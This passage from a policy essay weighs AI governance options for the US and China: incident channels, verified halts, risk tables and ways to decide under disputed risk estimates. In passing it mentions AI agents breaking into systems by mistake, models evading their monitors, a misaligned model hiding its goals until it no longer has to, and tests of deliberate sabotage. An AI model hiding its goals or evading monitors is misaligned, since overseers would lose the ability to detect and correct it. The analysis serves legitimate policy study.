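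Anthropic's rule covers only research meant to make future AI more capable. Its staff can still use the new model for safety research during the wait, which could help safety work catch up. But the same experiment often serves both purposes, since a better way to understand a model may also reveal how to improve it. A law would also need to define which models are a large enough advance to require a wait, or companies could release many small improvements and never wait.

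Companies could show outsiders whether they were keeping to such a rule. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures and report incidents. The evaluators could notice a company breaking the rule, but punishing it would require a law.

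An American law would not slow Chinese developers, so Amodei combines it with foreign policy. In his November essay, he recalls that the plan he set out in September was for America to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Both parts are defensible, but they conflict, because China would be accepting limits on AI from a country that was still trying to keep it behind.

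### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments have at least started talking about AI. China's commerce ministry counts a discussion during September's trade talks as the first dialogue on AI under that trade process, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Xi Jinping then came to Washington for a three-day summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November.

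The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi announced no limit on AI development, no inspections and no common safety standard. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Washington now uses "super intelligence" broadly, so much of the dialogue may concern more ordinary systems.

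By November 11, the US government had formally established the dialogue with China, and the two countries were still setting up a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents. This account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks to an American audience, as reported in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear from his remarks whether the November round had taken place.

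An incident channel between the United States and China could help even without a treaty, and neither country would have to slow its AI research. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. China might think the American government had attacked it. American officials could quickly call to explain the accident and help engineers on both sides stop the break-in. The call would help only if the Americans had noticed the break-in and the Chinese believed them, which is a reason to set up the channel in advance.

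### A verified halt and the power to enforce it

A verified halt would go much further. America and China would both stop training models above an agreed size, and each would let the other check. Inspectors could count chips, measure data centres' electricity use and examine records of large training runs.

While the halt lasted, neither country could lose control of a new, more powerful model or use one to dominate the other. Researchers would get time to work on alignment. The two countries would also have less reason to strike first, although a suspicion of cheating could cause a crisis. The main obstacle is getting China to agree, especially since a halt would preserve America's lead.

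Another objection is that a halt might lead to the authoritarian capture it is meant to prevent. If other countries or private groups could eventually build superintelligence, two governments could not keep the world safe on their own. Someone would need authority to inspect computers everywhere and punish countries that refused. An organisation with that much power, and perhaps the only advanced AI still running, could become a global dictatorship.

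Supporters of a halt can reply that verification doesn't have to be so intrusive. Inspectors could monitor the few chipmakers and the enormous data centres that Katzke and Futerman describe without monitoring personal computers, much as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants without searching homes. An agreement between two countries also wouldn't require a world government. Each could withdraw if the other cheated, so enforcement would rely in large part on the threat of a renewed race.

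This reply is convincing for the next few years but weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. It would take about 3,000 in five years and about 100 in ten. Inspectors who began with a few dozen giant data centres would end up having to monitor ordinary businesses.

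Chips that enforce an agreement automatically would reduce the need for inspectors, but whoever controlled the locks could switch off a political opponent's computers. A halt with a fixed end date would carry less of this risk than a permanent ban. The countries could use the time to improve alignment and verification, then decide whether another few years would be worth the extra surveillance.

### Which measures lower both risks

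Securing model weights is the clearest risk-superior measure because it should lower the risks of both loss of control and foreign capture, as long as independent auditors keep their access. Short, well-designed tests nearly qualify because they reduce the risk of loss of control and delay America by only a few weeks. The incident channel and the limits on domestic surveillance each reduce one danger and seem to do little to increase the others. A government could adopt all of these measures without deciding whether dictatorship is worse than losing control of AI.

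A single national project mostly moves along the frontier, accepting more risk at home for less risk from abroad. A long delay that only America observes also mostly moves along the frontier, whether it comes from a capability limit, a speed limit or slow testing. Export controls are harder to classify because their effect on loss of control is uncertain. The coalition could be risk-superior if it deterred China without provoking it. A verified halt could also be risk-superior if the inspections worked and stayed limited.

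In the table, "supported" means events have borne out an important part of the mechanism, "argued" means the case rests on reasoning, and "unknown" means even the direction of the effect is unclear.

| Measure | Loss of control | Foreign capture | Domestic capture | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip export controls** | Unknown | Lower (supported) | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Security for model weights** | Lower (argued) | Lower (argued) | Lower if it restricts leaders too (argued) | Unknown |
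| **Mandatory outside tests** | Lower (supported) | Higher if tests are slow (argued) | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Limits on domestic surveillance and weapons** | Unknown | Little change (argued) | Lower (argued) | Little change (argued) |
| **Coalition of democracies** | Lower (argued) | Lower (argued) | Lower if members enforce the rules (argued) | Unknown |
| **Single national project** | Unknown | Lower (argued) | Higher (argued) | Higher (argued) |
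| **Limit based on perplexity** | Unknown | Higher if China stays out (argued) | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Legal speed limit on self-improvement** | Lower (argued) | Higher if China stays out (argued) | Unknown | Unknown |
| **US-China incident channel** | Lower (argued) | Little change (argued) | Little change (argued) | Lower (argued) |
| **Verified US-China halt** | Lower while it holds (argued) | Lower while it holds (argued) | Unknown | Unknown |

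## Choosing a strategy when the sizes of the risks are disputed

A year-long delay, unlike better security for model weights, forces a government to weigh the two catastrophes against each other, and its advisers may never agree on how likely each one is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts it at 0%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, puts it at almost 100%, with the other estimates in between.

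### What people disagree about

People who argue about racing may disagree about how likely each catastrophe is, how much racing changes that likelihood, or how bad each catastrophe would be. They often argue about overall likelihood, although only the changes in likelihood caused by racing affect the break-even ratio.

Evidence could narrow the disagreement about the effects of racing. Researchers can look at whether companies cut back on testing when a rival releases a model, whether Beijing spends more on AI after an American breakthrough, and how many more alignment problems can be solved with an extra six months. The overall likelihood of either catastrophe is harder to study because neither has happened.

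The severity of a risk depends on both facts and values. Whether a dictatorship could last a thousand years is a factual question, even though nobody can test it in advance. But no experiment can settle whether an unfree life is worth half as much as a free one, because that is a question of values.

Factual disagreements can also persist after long debate. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a 2023 project that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains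 little of the gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The break-ins of 2026 are closer to the real-world demonstrations that the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, but most of the disagreement could remain.

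Part of the dispute was about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Someone who expects the danger in 2450 can take it seriously and still see little reason for a delay now.

### When a disagreement changes the decision

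Racing has the lower expected loss if the severity ratio is above the break-even ratio. Two people can disagree enormously about the severity ratio and still reach the same answer if their estimates are both above or both below the break-even ratio.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran White House regulatory review under President Obama, makes a similar point in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. Likewise, if capture is no worse than loss of control, and racing lowers the chance of capture by at most 2 percentage points but raises the chance of loss of control by 3 to 10, slowing is better whatever the exact increase. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project thought a 1% chance that most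 of humanity dies called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The gap between the two groups is wide enough to matter for many decisions, though. Suppose racing makes everyone's estimate of loss of control a quarter higher. Racing then adds 5 points for a worried person who starts at 20% and 0.03 points for a sceptic who starts at 0.12%. If capture is half as bad as loss of control, the worried person should race only if doing so lowers the chance of capture by more than 10 points, while the sceptic's threshold is 0.06 points.

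Now suppose a president has two advisers, Anna and Ben, with the following views.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control if America slows** | 30% | 4% |
| **Loss of control if America races** | 40% | 5% |
| **Capture if America slows** | 10% | 20% |
| **Capture if America races** | 6% | 12% |
| **Severity ratio** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Break-even ratio** | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125 |
| **Advice** | Slow | Race |

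Anna and Ben will probably spend most of their time arguing about China, and that time would be wasted. If Anna accepted that racing lowers the chance of capture by 8 points, her break-even ratio would fall to 1.25. If she also accepted that capture is as bad as loss of control, her severity ratio would rise to 1, and she would still advise slowing. If Ben accepted all of Anna's views about capture, his break-even ratio would be 0.25 and his severity ratio 0.5, and he would still advise racing.

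The president should spend the research budget on estimating how much racing adds to the chance of losing control, because that is the input that could change the decision. Anna would switch to racing if she learned that it adds less than 2 percentage points, and Ben would switch to slowing if he learned that it adds more than 8. If the answer were between those numbers, they would still disagree, and the decision would depend on their views about China.

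### Why fear of China and optimism about alignment go together

Real advisers often resemble Anna or Ben. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described two frames for thinking about advanced AI in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from haste, so countries should build trust and take their time. In the "competition" frame, it matters most which governments and companies develop it first. Karnofsky observed that people who expect alignment to be very hard tend to favour caution, while those who expect it to be easy are often more interested in competition.

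That is reasonable, since the difficulty of alignment affects how dangerous a race is. The two camps also seem to disagree about China, which is odder, because Xi Jinping's intentions have no bearing on whether a neural network will adopt the goals its developers want. Optimists about alignment do have more reason to fear Chinese AI, since China could rule with a superintelligence only if it could control the system, but that doesn't make the Chinese government any more hostile.

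Motivated reasoning probably explains some of the pattern. It is comforting to believe a race is safe if you think only a race can stop a tyrant, or to believe China would keep a treaty if you want one. People also study what seems important to them, so someone who expects every superintelligence to escape control has little reason to learn about the governments that might build one.

Social circles may also matter. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups in their study, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think people mostly treat a respected colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. But ten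 advisers from one circle provide much less evidence than ten who reached the same view separately.

This clustering leaves some possibilities without an advocate. If alignment is hard and China is also dangerous, racing might add 10 percentage points to the risk of losing control of AI, while slowing might add 8 to the risk of authoritarian capture. Both options are terrible, so this case needs the most planning, but one camp will deny that China is much of a threat and the other will deny that alignment is much of a problem. Hardly anyone prepares for the opposite case either, in which alignment is easy, China is cautious, and America needs neither a crash programme nor a treaty. A president could reduce this bias by asking China specialists about China and alignment researchers about alignment, then having someone else combine the answers.

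Karnofsky takes both the competition and caution frames seriously, but he expects people to overrate competition because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an impersonal disaster, speeding up AI is lucrative, and misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These are good reasons to distrust enthusiasm for a race, but they aren't evidence that China is harmless. People can also favor caution for bad reasons, such as the hope that a hostile government will respond to kindness.

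### Averaging the estimates

The obvious way to deal with disagreement is to average the estimates and choose the option with the lower expected loss. If a 1% chance of losing control counts as one point of harm, then by Anna's figures racing adds 10 points and removes 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it is 8 points worse than slowing. By Ben's, it adds 1 and removes 8, so it is 7 points better. If the president trusts them equally, slowing is better by half a point. It is better whenever Anna's view gets more than 7 ÷ 15, or about 47%, of the weight.

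Unfortunately, the result depends on the unit. Suppose one point instead stands for the harm of a 1% chance of capture. Anna thinks loss of control is twice as bad as capture, so by her figures racing is now worse by 10 × 2 − 4 = 16 points. Ben thinks the two are equally bad, so his figure is still 7. Slowing now wins if Anna gets more than 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%, of the weight. A president who gives her 40% should race on the old scale and slow on the new one, although neither adviser has changed their mind.

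This happens because Anna and Ben have different values, and the calculation doesn't show whether Anna considers loss of control worse than Ben does or considers capture milder. Philosophers have the same problem with moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which values are right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a form of averaging in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), much of which is about how to compare theories that measure value on different scales.

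Averaging also needs weights, and people who have no idea whom to trust may treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary. For example, if the possible outcomes are loss of control, capture and neither, capture gets a one-in-three chance. Merely listing foreign and domestic capture separately raises the total chance of capture to one in two.

### Avoiding the worst case

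Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people know what could happen but can't assign probabilities. In these situations, some recommend the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either give you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either give you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice. According to an article in Lawfare, AI is a prime example of a technology that warrants this approach.

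*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) argues that the maximin rule is usually "a terrible idea" in regulation, because following it everywhere would use up money that could prevent more likely harms. Sunstein thinks the rule makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, their possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't cost too much.

Racing and slowing fail the first of these tests. If America races, it may lose control of its AI, and if it slows, China may lose control of its own. Either option could also lead to a permanent dictatorship, so both have the same worst outcome, whichever catastrophe is worse.

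Maximin can seem to give an answer when the worst outcome of one option is understated. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. It lists extinction as the consequence of wrongly continuing, and lost benefits and falling behind other countries as the consequences of wrongly halting. On that description, maximin favours the halt. But falling behind would be much worse than this suggests if the country ahead became a permanent global dictatorship. Maximin better supports a verified halt by every country, because that would reduce the danger everywhere.

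Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That is good advice about a pandemic, but it is harder to accept when the precautions might help a dictator.

### Looking for options that survive the disagreement

Researchers at RAND helped develop a method called robust decision making for problems such as long-term water supply, where forecasts differ widely. Analysts test each option against many sets of estimates, look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, and work out what would make it fail. The table shows how many points worse each option is than the best one, measured by loss of control. The third row is invented.

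| | If Anna is right | If Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 8 | 0 |
| **Slowing** | 0 | 7 |
| **A short delay with a planned end** | 3 | 2 |

The short delay isn't the best option in either column, but it is never more than 3 points from the best. Not every compromise has this advantage. A delay long enough to lose the lead but too short to solve any alignment problems could score badly in both columns.

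Another way to judge a strategy's robustness is to count the conditions it needs to succeed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher judge strategies by four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. They favour building the ability to halt AI development and then halting it. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* notes that this strategy appears to depend on the fewest conditions. But the count can mislead, because some conditions are much less likely than others. A plan that needs five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, has about a 17% chance of success. That is still better than a plan that needs only one condition, such as Chinese agreement, if that condition has a 10% chance.

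Keeping the ability to change course is also valuable if more information will arrive later. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that racing is 4 points worse than slowing if alignment is hard and 7 points better if it is easy. Racing now beats slowing by an average of 1.5 points. A government that first learned the answer would slow in the hard case and race in the easy one, which beats always slowing by an average of 3.5 points. The information is therefore worth 2 points, and a delay that reliably provides it is worthwhile if the delay itself loses less than 2 points.

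Slowing isn't always easy to reverse. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that computing power would keep accumulating during an agreed slowdown. If the agreement then collapsed, countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before, and the new race would be faster than the one they had stopped. He proposes destroying data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. This would restore something like the original position, but governments might hesitate to destroy machines that much of their economy had come to depend on.

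### Bargaining between the camps

Anna and Ben could also negotiate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested handling moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament in which each view gets seats in proportion to its credibility and the delegates make deals. Deals are possible because the camps care most about different things.

Suppose America will race if there is no deal. A long delay gains Anna 8 points and costs Ben 7, so he refuses. A short delay combined with tighter chip controls might gain Anna 4 and Ben 2. A shorter delay with even better security might gain each of them 3. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of gains, which here is the last one, since 3 × 3 = 9 and 4 × 2 = 8. If Anna used a unit half as large, her gains would double and the products would be 18 and 16, so the choice would stay the same. Nash's method therefore avoids the problem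 with averaging, where changing the units can change the choice.

This rule has other problems. The outcome depends on what happens without a deal, so Ben's camp is in a stronger position while companies are already racing than it would be if they needed permission to continue. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose. A camp that is badly wrong about the facts gets as much from the rule as one that is right.

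### Promises that depend on events

A conditional commitment, which is a promise to act if a stated event occurs, can win support from people who disagree about whether it will. Suppose Anna expects models to start evading their monitors and Ben doesn't. Both can accept a promise to slow down if that happens, because Anna expects the promise to take effect and Ben expects never to have to act on it.

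A strategy can also be conditional on a rival's behaviour. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. America could keep the rules only as long as China did too. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how such a deal could let both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect.

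Triggers have to come early enough for the response to work. In London's long-term flood plan for the Thames, for example, planners monitor sea level and other indicators and schedule decisions early enough to finish new defences before the city needs them. This is harder with AI because, as Kokotajlo points out, a capable misaligned model might hide its goals until it no longer had to. A trigger that requires proof of misalignment could therefore come too late. It is safer to act when developers lose the ability to check for misalignment, for instance when testers can no longer catch a model they have told to sabotage its work.

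The strength of evidence a trigger needs depends on the cost of the response. Suppose a six-week pause costs 0.5 points if the alarm is false and saves 2 points if it is real. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 2) = 20%.

A long halt that would either lose 7 points or gain 8 is worthwhile only if the chance of the gain is above 47%. Weak signs should therefore be enough to trigger responses that would do little harm if mistaken, while those that could do a lot of harm should require strong signs.

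A plan needs triggers for both loss of control and authoritarian capture, because people who fear capture will see a plan that covers only loss of control as one-sided.

| Risk | Trigger | Response | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Independent testers can no longer catch deliberate sabotage by a model | Pause training of more capable models until they can | The model may recognise the test |
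| **Foreign capture** | China pools its chips in a secret project | Shorten or end a unilateral delay | Officials may exaggerate the threat |
| **Domestic capture** | A developer or agency shuts auditors out of its best model | Cut off that project's computing power | The developer may have an honest security reason |

Evidence about a foreign rival needs as much scrutiny as evidence about a model. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when America was ahead. Outsiders should also judge whether a triggering event has occurred, because a company that sets its own triggers can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Each promise to slow down needs a stated condition for speeding up again, or Ben will reasonably suspect that the slowdown is permanent.

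The choice is hardest if testers lose the ability to check American models just as China begins a sprint. A government should decide in advance which trigger takes priority. A good argument for putting loss of control first is that a superintelligence America can't control won't protect it from China. Officials could still respond to China in other ways, such as tightening chip controls or urgently proposing that both countries stop.

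### Plans for different levels of political will

The best strategy also depends on how much governments and companies are willing to give up. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has worked on a set of plans for different levels of political will. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises the versions of these plans in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

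| Plan | Strategy | Who has to be willing |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | Shut down development | The major powers, for as long as it lasts |
| **A** | Slow down together under verification | America and China |
| **B** | Sabotage rival projects to gain time | The American government |
| **C** | Use up the lead on safety work | The leading company, or a government that won't risk losing to China |
| **D** | Race to superintelligence | Nobody in charge |

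Plan A would publish nearly all AI research except the model weights and deliberately let other countries and companies catch up. Anna would like this, because companies would have less reason to rush and outsiders could see what values the companies were training into their models. Ben would object that America was giving up its lead in exchange for inspections. So Plan A lowers the risk of foreign capture only if the inspections work and if several equally matched countries are less likely to produce a dictator than one leading country with rivals close behind. Greenblatt thinks a partial or badly executed version would still help. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and prefers a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to adopt Plan S.

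Plan C is more modest. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of work by Greenblatt and a co-author, assumes that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months. The company would continue until its models were capable enough to take over AI research and safety work from people, then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. The roadmap warns that an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome. An earlier slowdown could leave the lead over China almost intact if China's progress came mainly from leaked American models and methods, because China would slow down too. American companies could then match the pace China would have set by itself.

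Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Campaigners therefore have to decide whether to aim for Plan A or settle for something easier. Suppose, with invented numbers for the other plans, that Plan D has a 50% chance of catastrophe and Plan C has 35%. If a campaign for Plan C succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to Plan D, the overall chance of catastrophe is 42.5%. If a failed campaign for Plan A also led to Plan D, it would need more than a 21% chance of success to do better, which is slightly above the top of the team's range. But if Greenblatt is right about partial versions, a failed campaign for Plan A might still leave some inspections and openness in place, and a much smaller chance of full success would justify it.
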